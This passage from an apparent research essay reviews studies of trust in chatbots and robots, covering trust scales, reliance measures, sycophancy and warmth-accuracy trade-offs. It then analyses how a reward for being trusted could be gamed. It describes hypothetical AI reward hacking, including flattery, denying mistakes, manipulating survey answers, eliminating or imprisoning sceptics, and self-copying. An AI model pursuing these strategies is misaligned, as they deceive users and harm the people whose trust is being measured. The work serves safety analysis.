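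Shang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online and kept the answers of the 151 who passed quality checks. Each person read two short scenarios about an assistant and rated it on all 33 pairs. The assistant was either human or AI, and the scenario gave either cognitive or affective reasons for trusting or distrusting it. The stakes also varied, from a study tutor to a self-driving taxi, and so did the respondent's prior experience with the assistant.

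They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found two groups. They dropped six pairs that did not clearly belong to either group and kept 18 for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. Cronbach's alpha was 0.98 for the cognitive scale and 0.96 for the affective one. Both are very high, partly because the scenarios described either a plainly good or a plainly bad assistant, which pushed all the answers in the same direction. The two groups of answers correlated at 0.78, about as strongly as cognitive and affective trust in leaders did in the studies that Legood and colleagues pooled.

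The pairs they dropped include "malicious – benevolent", "harmful – well-intentioned" and "insincere – sincere". On the nine remaining affective pairs, respondents rate how empathetic, sensitive, personal, caring, altruistic, cordial, responsive, open-minded and patient the assistant is. Most of these describe its manner, and only "altruistic" and perhaps "caring" describe its motives. The scale therefore measures little of what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence, and a polite chatbot could score well on it whatever its makers had designed it to do. The pairs also describe the assistant rather than the respondent's feelings about it, which was Legood and colleagues' main complaint about McAllister's affective items.

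The evidence for two kinds of trust instead of one is weaker than it looks. Shang and colleagues report a confirmatory test as part of their second study, in which 44 people each rated two chatbots. But the test has 494 degrees of freedom, which fits the original 33 adjective pairs and not the final 27, and its other statistics match the 302 responses from the first study. It therefore seems to have reused the data that first suggested the two groups. The two-group model also beat a baseline that appears to treat all the adjective pairs as unrelated, which hardly anyone would defend. McAllister's test was better because it compared two kinds of trust with a single kind.

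In the second study, participants read conversations in which a user told a chatbot that he had been feeling lonely and asked what to do. Shang and colleagues had ChatGPT write one set of replies to inspire affective trust and another without the qualities that inspire it. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale, but also 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. Gill and colleagues had found a similar effect with their imaginary colleague Peter.

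In a third study, 168 participants read two conversations with a chatbot, one about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict with someone. The study varied whether the chatbot inspired high or low cognitive trust and high or low affective trust. Participants then rated their overall trust in it from 1 to 7. Compared with a chatbot that was low on both, one that was high only on cognitive trust scored about 2.7 points higher, and one that was high only on affective trust scored about 1.7 points higher. However, a warmer manner made little difference when the chatbot already seemed competent. This may be a ceiling effect, since someone who already rates a chatbot 6 out of 7 cannot go much higher. The pattern also disappeared when Shang and colleagues analysed participants' scores on the cognitive and affective trust scales instead of the versions they had read.

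Shang and colleagues recommend that designers use emotion to build trust only when a system is already reliable and accurate. If their result holds, an AI rewarded for overall trust would have the opposite incentive, because warmth would increase trust most among people who doubted its competence.

Researchers measure trust with different questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, measured each kind of trust with five items. Cheng and colleagues used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which divides trust into performance and moral trust. The scores are hard to compare. Honesty, for example, counts towards cognitive trust in the scale by Shang and colleagues but towards moral trust in the one Cheng and colleagues used.

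### Measures of reliance

Researchers can also measure what people do with an AI's advice. When the task is to estimate a number, a common measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager thinks she will need 100 beds next week. An AI advises 140, and she settles on 120. Her weight on advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the AI agrees with her first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also requires a first estimate, which people who go straight to a chatbot may never make.

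Appropriate reliance means giving advice about as much weight as it deserves, which may not be a high weight. If the manager and the AI make independent errors that are equally large on average, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's advice gives her the most accurate estimates in the long run. If the AI's errors are instead typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8. To judge whether someone's reliance is appropriate, a researcher therefore needs to know how accurate both the person and the AI are.

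For yes-or-no decisions, researchers distinguish between over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Suppose an AI examines 100 X-rays for fractures and is right about 80 of them. Three doctors use its advice in different ways:

| Doctor | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
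| Follows it 80% of the time, at random | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100 |

A count of accepted advice would not distinguish the doctor who follows the AI at random from the one who follows it only when it is right, since both accept its advice 80 times. The first doctor seems well calibrated, because he follows an AI that is right 80% of the time in 80% of cases. But he lacks the ability to tell good advice from bad, which Lee and See included in what they called resolution.

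*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures how often people switch to an AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, and compares this with the trust they reported after the previous problem. It predicts that people with high trust will accept more wrong answers and people with low trust will reject more correct ones. A designer who rewarded an AI for trust would therefore want to know which of these errors its users were making. The paper also reports that in earlier studies people's general propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI. This fits the Spanish results of Carlin and colleagues, in which survey answers predicted behaviour much better when the survey and the behaviour concerned the same sort of person.

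Personal advice is harder to assess because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, moral and personal questions may have no single correct answer. Without one, researchers can count how often people follow advice, but they can't determine how often people should have followed it.

### Reported trust compared with reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) compares reported trust with reliance in an experiment on fact-checking with an AI. Participants who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its recommendation, with a correlation of 0.425. Reported trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Carlin and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.11, between answers to the generalised trust question and behaviour in the trust game. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the fact-checking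 experiment rated and used the same AI within a single task.

The questions may also have been partly about reliance. They came from a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions, and someone who says she intends to depend on an AI is predicting her own behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation but treats the scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". On that reading, people who say they rely on an AI tend to do so, which is a much less surprising result.

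*Show me the evidence* also reports negative correlations between trust and reliance within each of its three groups of participants, which saw different kinds of explanation from the AI. The correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, and the weakest was not statistically significant. The overall correlation could still be positive if a group that trusted the AI more than the others also followed it more. But the type of explanation would have to account for about half of the variation in both trust and reliance. That would be a very large effect for a change in explanation, so an error in the figures seems at least as likely. Until someone resolves this, the overall correlation is weak support for using reported trust to predict reliance.

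Participants with little trust in the AI sometimes checked the evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If she then followed advice that turned out to be correct, her behaviour would count as reliance, even though she accepted the advice because of the evidence and not because she trusted the AI.

People who use AI more often also tend to trust it more. In *CompanionSim* (2026), which evaluates human-like behaviour in chatbots, frequent users in an American sample rated chatbots higher on cognitive trust (a coefficient of 0.51), affective trust (0.45) and likability (0.19). People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it through use.

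### Flattering chatbots

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

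They then tested whether people trust a chatbot that behaves this way. In a live experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those whose chatbot took their side rated it 0.43 points higher on performance trust and 0.45 points higher on moral trust than the others rated theirs, about 8 and 9 per cent more. They were also more willing to use it again, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

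The flattery also made participants more convinced that they had been in the right (by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to make amends (by 0.49 points). In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in a dilemma, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

The experiment in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had no neutral chatbot, so the difference in trust may partly reflect dislike of the disapproving one. That chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results are good evidence that people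 trust an AI more when it sides with them than when it condemns them, but they don't show whether flattery gains more trust than balanced advice.

Cheng and colleagues measured more than liking, but did not measure affective trust separately. Their moral trust score combines six qualities, including truthfulness and integrity. Two of the six, being considerate and having goodwill, are close to affective trust. Participants also described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "honest", so at least some thought they were judging its conduct and not just enjoying the praise.

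Sun and Wang varied agreement and compliments separately to test how a chatbot's flattery changes users' cognitive and affective trust. In their experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept to a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Adopting the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when the tone was complimentary, apparently because the chatbot then seemed less authentic.

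An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, with 804 participants and imagined dilemmas, provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Taking the user's side raised moral trust less when the reply had a warm, human-like tone than when it was machine-like. Tone alone had no significant effect on either kind of trust. An AI optimized for trust might therefore do best by agreeing with people in a dry, impartial tone. Users would find this harder to notice than gushing praise, and a questionnaire would not distinguish the resulting trust from trust in an honest adviser.

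Liking and affective trust can also change separately. In *CompanionSim*, a chatbot's claims about its relationship with the user reduced likability and both kinds of trust. Claims about personal relationships also reduced both kinds of trust, but the paper does not list likability among their effects. Taken together, the behaviours meant to create companionship had no significant effect on affective trust, and the estimate was slightly negative. Designers cannot assume that making a chatbot act like a friend will raise its affective trust scores.

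### Warm chatbots and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a chatbot sound warmer also makes its answers less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then further trained five language models from 2024 on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers.

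The warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 points for general knowledge. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with a question, so the warm models were least reliable with some of the users who might most want a warm reply. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

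To test other explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the difference in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

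Ibrahim and colleagues measured how warm the replies were, using a computer measure and human ratings, but not whether anyone trusted the models, so their experiment does not establish that warm models gain trust. In the second study by Shang and colleagues, warmer replies raised both affective and cognitive trust, but the study did not measure accuracy. No experiment described here trained a model to be warm and then measured both its errors and its users' trust. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both together, or training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

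### Warning labels

If flattery gains undeserved trust, a warning might reduce that trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

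The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, all small effects. Neither warning significantly changed how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence on them.

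The data support a weaker conclusion, that the warnings may have slightly reduced both trust and influence. Participants' conviction that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations under the two warnings, close to the fall in performance trust. The confidence intervals allow for reductions of up to about 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15, and the data did not rule that out for this outcome. The measures of influence were also self-reported, so it is unknown whether the warnings changed what participants later did about their conflicts.

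The warnings did not significantly change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot. These feelings are the closest thing to affective trust that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, and they suggest that flattery may work through them. If so, a chatbot rewarded for making users feel cared for would have lost almost none of its reward when users learned that it flattered them.

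## What a trust-based reward function must specify

A designer who wants to reward an AI for being trusted has to turn trust into a number that a computer can calculate. In its simplest form, the trust-maximiser's reward is

R = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ e(i, t)

Here *i* is a person and *t* is a period of time, say a year, counted from 0. The term *e*(*i*, *t*) is the designer's estimate of how much person *i* trusts the AI in year *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Σ signs add up everyone's estimates for each year and then add the years together. The discount factor is γ (gamma), and multiplying by γᵗ makes each year count for less than the one before. *R* is the total reward, whose expected value the AI tries to maximise.

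Suppose only two patients use a medical AI, and their trust in it stays at 0.5 and 0.7 for three years. With γ at 0.9, the reward is 1.2 + (0.9 × 1.2) + (0.81 × 1.2), or about 3.25.

Robotics researchers already use a measure similar to a trust-based reward function. The area under the trust curve, mentioned in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie et al., 2018), adds up yes-or-no measurements of a person's trust over a whole session with a robot. A researcher studying one person, one robot and one session can ignore most of the choices that the designer of a trust-maximising AI has to make.

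### Whose trust counts

Under the proposal, only the opinions of clear-minded adults who are free of drugs and psychological pressure would count. This stops the AI from gaining reward by drugging people, but it also lets the AI exclude its critics. If it locked up everyone who distrusted it, the prisoners would be under psychological pressure, so their opinions would no longer count.

Whether the AI would gain from this depends on whether the designer rewards total or average trust. Suppose ten patients use the medical AI. Nine trust it at 0.8 and one sceptic trusts it at 0.2, so the total is 7.4 and the average is 0.74. If the sceptic dies, the total falls to 7.2 but the average rises to 0.8. An AI rewarded for average trust therefore gains from the death of anyone who trusts it less than average, and there is such a person unless everyone trusts it equally.

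Adding up everyone's trust protects sceptics, but it also rewards the AI for increasing the population. Eight billion people who trust the AI at 0.9 give a total of 7.2 billion, while sixteen billion who trust it at 0.5 give 8 billion, so the AI would earn more reward from the larger, less trusting population. The proposers accepted that their goal would encourage an AI to maximise the number of humans.

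One reader feared that the AI might win people's trust and then kill everybody too quickly for anyone to change their mind. The proposers replied that total trust stops growing when everyone is dead. That is right, but it doesn't solve the problem if the reward is average trust or the percentage of people who follow the AI's advice. With nobody left, both become 0 divided by 0, and the reward depends on how the programmer handled that case. Continuing to count dead people's trust doesn't help either, because, as the same reader pointed out, an AI might then prefer many births and many deaths to a stable population.

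Even the total protects the sceptic only because the scale starts at zero. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes distrust from an absence of trust. Someone who has never heard of the medical AI has no trust in it, whereas someone who distrusts it thinks it may act against her interests and refuses to depend on it. A designer might reasonably give distrust a negative score, but if the sceptic scored −0.6, her death would raise the total from 6.6 to 7.2.

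One solution is to fix the list of people when the AI starts work and give anyone who dies the lowest possible score from then on. Births then have no effect on the reward, and deaths can never raise it. However, the AI would get no reward for earning the trust of people born later, and in little more than a century everyone on the list would be dead and nothing the AI did could change its reward.

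### Trust in what

A trust-based reward function must specify which system the trust is in. The proposers' goal is trust in "it", and they admitted that the word is unclear. An advanced AI could be a network of loosely connected systems, and it might copy itself to avoid destruction. If the designer adds up trust in every copy, a patient who trusts the AI at 0.8 contributes 0.8 when there is one copy and 1.6 when there are two, although her opinion has not changed. If only trust in the original counts, the AI can have its copies do whatever would reduce that trust if it did them itself.

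The proposers suggested tying trust to a brand, such as Google, rather than to a particular machine. The AI would then have an incentive to control where its brand appears. It could put the brand on every interface it runs and on books it has written, and license it to other AIs that met its standards of honesty.

But the proposers saw that a brand can be attached to anything. The AI could buy products that people already trust and put its own label on them. If a chain of clinics bought a popular family practice and changed the sign, for example, the patients' trust in their old doctor would count as trust in the chain. The AI could also keep its brand off anything that might fail.

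The proposers said the definition of "it" would have to rule out buying trust in this way, but they left the definition to others. A designer might count only products that the AI made itself. She would then have to decide how much of a product the AI must make, and whether work by a copy or a subcontractor counts, which brings her back to the question the brand was meant to settle.

### Trust to do what

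The formula gives each person one number, but people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Most of them think it is more basic than two-place trust, in which A simply trusts B.

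The philosopher Katherine Hawley thinks that trust requires a commitment as well as reliance. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat what she leaves. I rely on her, but she hasn't committed to feeding me, so I have no right to feel betrayed if she finishes it one day. For Hawley, trusting a person in general means relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. An AI rewarded for this general trust could do well by making very few commitments.

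Other philosophers think two-place trust comes first. Paul Faulkner's example is an infant who trusts his mother without any thought of what he trusts her to do. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, since hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra is really love for some purpose. Karen Jones, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, objects that three-place accounts leave out a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. If Faulkner is right, a questionnaire about particular tasks might miss a child's trust in her mother, which was one of the proposers' examples.

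A single number would still be dangerous in practice because it hides what the person trusts the AI to do. Suppose a patient trusts a medical AI at 0.9 to identify rashes and at 0.3 to set drug doses. Her average is 0.6, and the AI can keep it there by raising her trust about rashes while her trust about doses falls. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want anyone who discusses trust in an AI to state the "contract", their term for the behaviour the person expects from it. In one of their examples, a model that assesses borrowers is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that it does better with some groups than with others. A loan officer who knows this can trust the model with the groups it assesses more accurately.

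Soh and colleagues measured how much trust differs between tasks. In their study, 32 people watched a household robot succeed or fail at picking up objects or navigating a room. The study also used a driving simulator, in which an automated car parked or handled junctions. Participants watched two tasks and rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that the machine could do these and three others. For the household robot, trust in the watched tasks differed on average by 0.28 points from trust in tasks of the same type, but by 1.78 points from trust in tasks of the other type.

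Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks that closely resembled the ones participants had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. A designer who used the general score would therefore mostly be measuring trust in tasks like those people had recently seen the robot do.

Success at a hard driving task raised trust in easier ones more than success at an easy task raised trust in harder ones. This makes sense with people, since a surgeon who can replace a hip can usually stitch a cut. But a machine that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at one that people find easy, and an AI rewarded for trust would have reason to give difficult demonstrations whether or not they were good evidence of how it handles ordinary work.

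The designer can give each task *x* its own estimate *e*(*i*, *x*, *t*) and a weight *q*ₓ, with the weights adding up to 1:

e(i, t) = Σₓ qₓ e(i, x, t)

The designer of the reward function must also choose how much weight each task gets. Equal weights let many trivial tasks outweigh a few important ones. If she weights tasks by how often people bring them to the AI, the AI can raise its reward by steering people towards the tasks for which they already trust it. Weights based on how much harm a mistake would do are harder to exploit, but somebody other than the AI has to work them out.

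### Which kinds of trust, and with what weights

A designer who wants both cognitive and affective trust has to decide how much each counts. The simplest rule uses a cognitive weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives affective trust the rest:

score = w × cognitive trust + (1 − w) × affective trust

Suppose the AI can follow one of two policies. Policy A is competent but reserved, and produces cognitive trust of 0.8 and affective trust of 0.4. Policy B is warmer but less careful, and produces cognitive trust of 0.6 and affective trust of 0.7. If the reward function gives cognitive trust a weight of *w* and affective trust a weight of 1 − *w*, A scores 0.4 + 0.4*w* and B scores 0.7 − 0.1*w*. The AI chooses A when *w* is above 0.6 and B when it is below, so the designer has to specify *w*.

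She might look for it in research on what each kind of trust is good for. In the pooled results of Legood and colleagues, the corrected correlation with team performance is 0.52 for cognitive trust and 0.41 for affective trust. If she makes the weights proportional to these figures, *w* is 0.52 / 0.93, or about 0.56, and the AI chooses B.

But the two kinds of trust have a correlation of 0.69 among teammates, so she could instead use regression, which weights each kind by what it predicts beyond the other. The regression weight for cognitive trust is (0.52 − 0.69 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.69²), or about 0.45, and the same calculation for affective trust gives about 0.10. Cognitive trust now has 82 per cent of the combined weight, and the AI chooses A. Both methods are defensible and use the same data.

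For voluntary help beyond the job, a regression using the corrected correlations for trust in leaders gives cognitive trust a slightly negative weight (about −0.07) and affective trust a weight of 0.45. An AI rewarded using those weights would gain a little by seeming less competent. These calculations are rough because the figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies. The correlations also vary across workplaces. For team performance, the middle 80 per cent of the estimated range runs from 0.28 to 0.76 for cognitive trust and from 0.15 to 0.67 for affective trust.

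The weight may also depend on the task. In Gill et al.'s experiment with real colleagues, competence accounted for about 70 per cent of the combined effect of competence and closeness on willingness to hand over work, but only about 20 per cent of their effect on willingness to confide. With these percentages as weights, the AI would choose A for people who wanted work done and B for people who wanted to talk. That seems better than using one weight for everything, though the percentages would have been different if the experimenters had described the colleagues' competence or closeness in more extreme terms.

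A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one kind of trust can always make up for a lack of the other. A designer who rejects this could use the lower of the two scores. Policy A would then get 0.4 and B would get 0.6, so B would win without any weights at all. Nothing in the psychology fixes the weight or the rule. Research can describe what tends to accompany each kind of trust, but the designer has to decide what she wants trust for. With separate weights for each task, her estimate becomes

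e(i, t) = Σₓ qₓ [wₓ c(i, x, t) + (1 − wₓ) a(i, x, t)]

where *c* is estimated cognitive trust and *a* is estimated affective trust.

### How to infer trust from conflicting indicators

Nobody can observe *c* or *a* directly. Statisticians deal with this sort of problem by treating trust as a hidden variable that influences things they can observe, such as survey answers and decisions to follow advice. For one person at one time, a simple measurement equation is

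yₖ = mₖ + bₖT + uₖ

*T* is the person's real trust, and *y*ₖ is the *k*th indicator of it, such as her answer on a questionnaire. *m*ₖ is the value the indicator would have if she had no trust, and *b*ₖ is how much the indicator rises as trust rises. *u*ₖ covers everything else that affects the indicator. In a trust game, this includes generosity and dislike of risk. With an AI adviser, it includes politeness and the lack of anyone else to ask. When a parent gives an unreliable teenager an important job, it includes the hope that being trusted will make him more reliable.

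The equation is useful only if the designer can work out *b* for each indicator, and two indicators are not enough. If she expresses everything in standard units and assumes that the *u* terms are unrelated to trust and to each other, the correlation between two indicators equals *b*₁ × *b*₂. Surveys and trust games correlate at about 0.11. Both could be weak measures, each with a *b* of about 0.33. The same correlation could also come from a strong survey measure with a *b* of 0.92 and a nearly worthless game measure with a *b* of 0.12, or the reverse.

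With three indicators she can solve the problem, because *b*₁² equals *r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃, where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second indicators, and so on. Suppose she has two questionnaires that correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with a record of whether people follow the AI's advice. The formula gives *b* as 0.77 for each questionnaire and 0.26 for the behaviour, so she concludes that the questionnaires are much better indicators of trust. If she had instead used two records of behaviour that correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with one questionnaire, she would have concluded that the records of behaviour are much better. The calculation assumes that indicators correlate only because of trust, but two questionnaires may also correlate because some people tick high numbers on every form.

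Suppose a designer has two indicators of trust that she believes are right on average, but they conflict. A patient's survey answers suggest a trust level of 0.9, and the patient's behaviour suggests 0.3. The standard method weights each indicator by one divided by the variance of its error, so the noisier one counts for less. If the error variance is 0.04 for the survey and 0.01 for behaviour, the estimate is 0.42. If the variances are swapped, the estimate is 0.78, so the AI's reward for the same patient nearly doubles because of an assumption about which indicator is noisier.

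*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes OPTIMo, a system that estimates a person's trust in a robot. It updates the estimate using the robot's performance, the person's interventions, and the person's reports of whether their trust has gone up or down and how they rate it from 0 to 1. Some robots already act on such estimates, including the table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018).

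Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a hidden-variable model to the decisions of 16 people in an online game set in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. In the model, a participant's trust is either high or low at any moment. The estimated probability of sending the robot on a simple delivery was 100 per cent when trust was high and 51 per cent when it was low.

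We can use these figures to infer a participant's trust from her decision. If high and low trust are equally likely at first, and she sends the robot on a simple delivery, the probability that her trust is high rises to 1 / (1 + 0.51), or 66 per cent. If she steers it herself, the probability drops to zero, because the model excludes people who trust the robot but have another reason not to use it.

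The game gave them a reason. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one cost 100, while steering earned a certain 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, and it would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to match steering. A participant who knew exactly how reliable the robot was, and cared only about these points, would have steered every time. The model would have classed her trust as low, although it was perfectly calibrated. (Steering took effort, so sending the robot was not necessarily a mistake.)

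Mangalindan and colleagues report that the model's estimates correspond to participants' own ratings of their trust from 1 to 10, which is some evidence that the hidden variable represents trust. However, with only 16 participants, they could hardly avoid pooling everyone's decisions to estimate one set of probabilities. The model therefore assumes that the same level of trust leads to the same behaviour in everybody.

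These models were not built to withstand reward hacking. A designer estimates *m*, *b* and the usual size of *u* from people whom no AI was trying to influence. An AI rewarded for the estimate of trust can then raise *y* through *u*, and the estimate will rise too, because trust was the most likely explanation for a higher *y* among those people.

### Why ratings may not add up across people

The formula adds trust across people, so it needs a scale with equal steps as well as a good measure of each person's trust. On a seven-point scale, a 6 indicates more trust than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may be smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because it gives only an order.

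A designer can't determine which policy produces more trust, and so which one the AI should choose, from the order of the answers alone. She also needs to know how much trust separates one answer from the next. Suppose one policy leads two patients to answer 4 each and another leads them to answer 2 and 7. The second policy has the higher total, 9 to 8. But if an answer of 2 stands for real trust of 0.1, a 4 for 0.6 and a 7 for 0.9, the order is the same and the first policy has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.0.

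Soh and colleagues subtracted people's seven-point trust ratings from one another, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. In the same paper, they analysed answers about participants' experience with robots and video games using a method that allows for unknown distances between answers. Researchers often treat ratings as ordinary numbers, and this may do little harm if they only want to know whether a large difference exists. But a system that maximises ratings will look for the actions that gain the most points, and some of those will exploit steps where the points overstate the change in trust.

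Comparing different people's trust ratings is even harder. One patient may reserve a 7 for a surgeon who has saved her life, while another gives a 7 to anyone polite. If both feel the same confidence in an AI, the second patient's rating adds more to the total. An AI with limited time would also score highest by concentrating on people whose ratings rise easily, even if their trust rises no more than anyone else's.

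To make trust ratings comparable across patients, a designer could rescale each patient's answers to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that all patients have felt the same extremes of trust. She could also ask them all to rate the same imaginary surgeon and adjust for how generously each one rates him. This assumes that they all imagine him alike and judge an AI by the standard they apply to him. Or she could compare each patient only with her own earlier answers, which avoids comparing patients until the AI has to decide whether a gain in one patient's trust outweighs a loss in another's.

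If a reward function measures trust by counting behaviours, such as delegating a task, its designer must decide how much each act is worth. Letting an AI book a restaurant is a smaller act of trust than letting it choose a cancer treatment, but a simple count treats them as equal.

### How much the future counts

The discount factor γ has no meaning until the designer also fixes the length of a period. If γ is 0.9 per year, trust a year from now counts 90 per cent as much as trust today. If it is 0.9 per week, trust a year from now counts only about 0.4 per cent as much.

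A low γ makes the AI short-sighted. The proposers worried that this would make deception more attractive, because an AI that gives little weight to later years loses little reward when people discover its lies. Results from the hospital game suggest that a short-sighted robot might learn to deny its mistakes. When the robot failed and then denied making a mistake, participants with high trust kept it with a probability of 88 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when it apologised and promised to do better. Each round introduced a robot with a new name, so no robot had to keep working with someone it had made excuses to. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but a reward for estimated trust in the next round would favour denial with anyone whose trust was high.

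A high γ creates the opposite danger. The proposers imagined an AI that prevents a self-destructive war by imprisoning everybody until it finds a way to settle other planets. The prisoners would hate it, but later generations might be grateful. This could be the best plan even for an AI that never lied.

In one plan, people trust the AI at 0.6 every year for ever, which is worth 0.6 / (1 − γ) per person. In another, the AI imprisons everybody for 50 years, during which nobody trusts it, and then everyone trusts it completely for ever, which is worth γ⁵⁰ / (1 − γ) per person. The second plan scores higher if γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.6, which requires γ to be above about 0.99. But if settling other planets makes the later population ten times as large, a total counts ten times as much trust, and the second plan scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.945. The designer therefore has to choose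 γ together with whether to use a total or an average.

The proposers hoped to balance the short and the long term but did not suggest a value for γ. There may be no safe value. If deception increased total reward whenever γ was below 0.96, and imprisonment did so whenever γ was above 0.945, every value would encourage at least one of them, and values between 0.945 and 0.96 would encourage both.

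A designer could instead forbid any plan in which trust falls below a set level in any year. That would rule out the prison, but it would also stop a medical AI from telling thousands of patients that it had got their doses wrong. She could forbid imprisonment by name, but she would also have to anticipate everything else an AI might do to people now for the sake of the future.

### The choices together

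| Choice | Options | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Clear-minded adults only | The AI can disqualify its critics |
| | Only people alive at the start | Later generations do not matter |
| How to combine people | Total | Rewards a larger, less trusting population; rewards deaths too if distrust is negative |
| | Average | Rewards the death of anyone below average; undefined if nobody is left |
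| What people trust | Every copy | More copies mean more reward |
| | The original system | Copies can do the damage |
| | A brand | The AI can buy trusted products and relabel them |
| Which task | One general number | Strength in one task hides weakness in another |
| | A number for each task | Someone must weight the tasks; may miss trust that concerns no particular task |
| Kinds of trust | Weighted sum | The weight decides which policy wins, and psychology does not fix it |
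| | The lower of the two | Ignores gains in the kind that is already higher |
| How to infer trust | Surveys | The AI can influence answers without changing trust |
| | Behaviour | Counts people who have no alternative or feel unable to refuse |
| | Hidden variable behind both | Depends on assumptions about error that may fail once the AI is rewarded |
| How to compare people | Add the raw ratings | Steps may be unequal, and people use scales differently |
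| | Rescale each person's answers | Assumes that everyone has felt the same extremes |
| How time counts | Low discount factor | Quick gains from deception can outweigh later losses |
| | High discount factor | The AI may sacrifice people now for trust later |
| | A minimum level of trust every year | Can forbid honest bad news |

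## Robots that plan with a model of human trust

Robotics researchers have built systems that plan with an estimate of how much a person trusts the robot, and some of these systems earn reward when trust goes up. They are the closest existing systems to a trust-maximiser, though each deals with only one person and a short task.

### Trust as a hidden state

These systems build on the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a problem in which an agent acts repeatedly. It lists the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. A computer can use this description to work out a policy, a rule that gives the best action in every state, taking later rewards into account.

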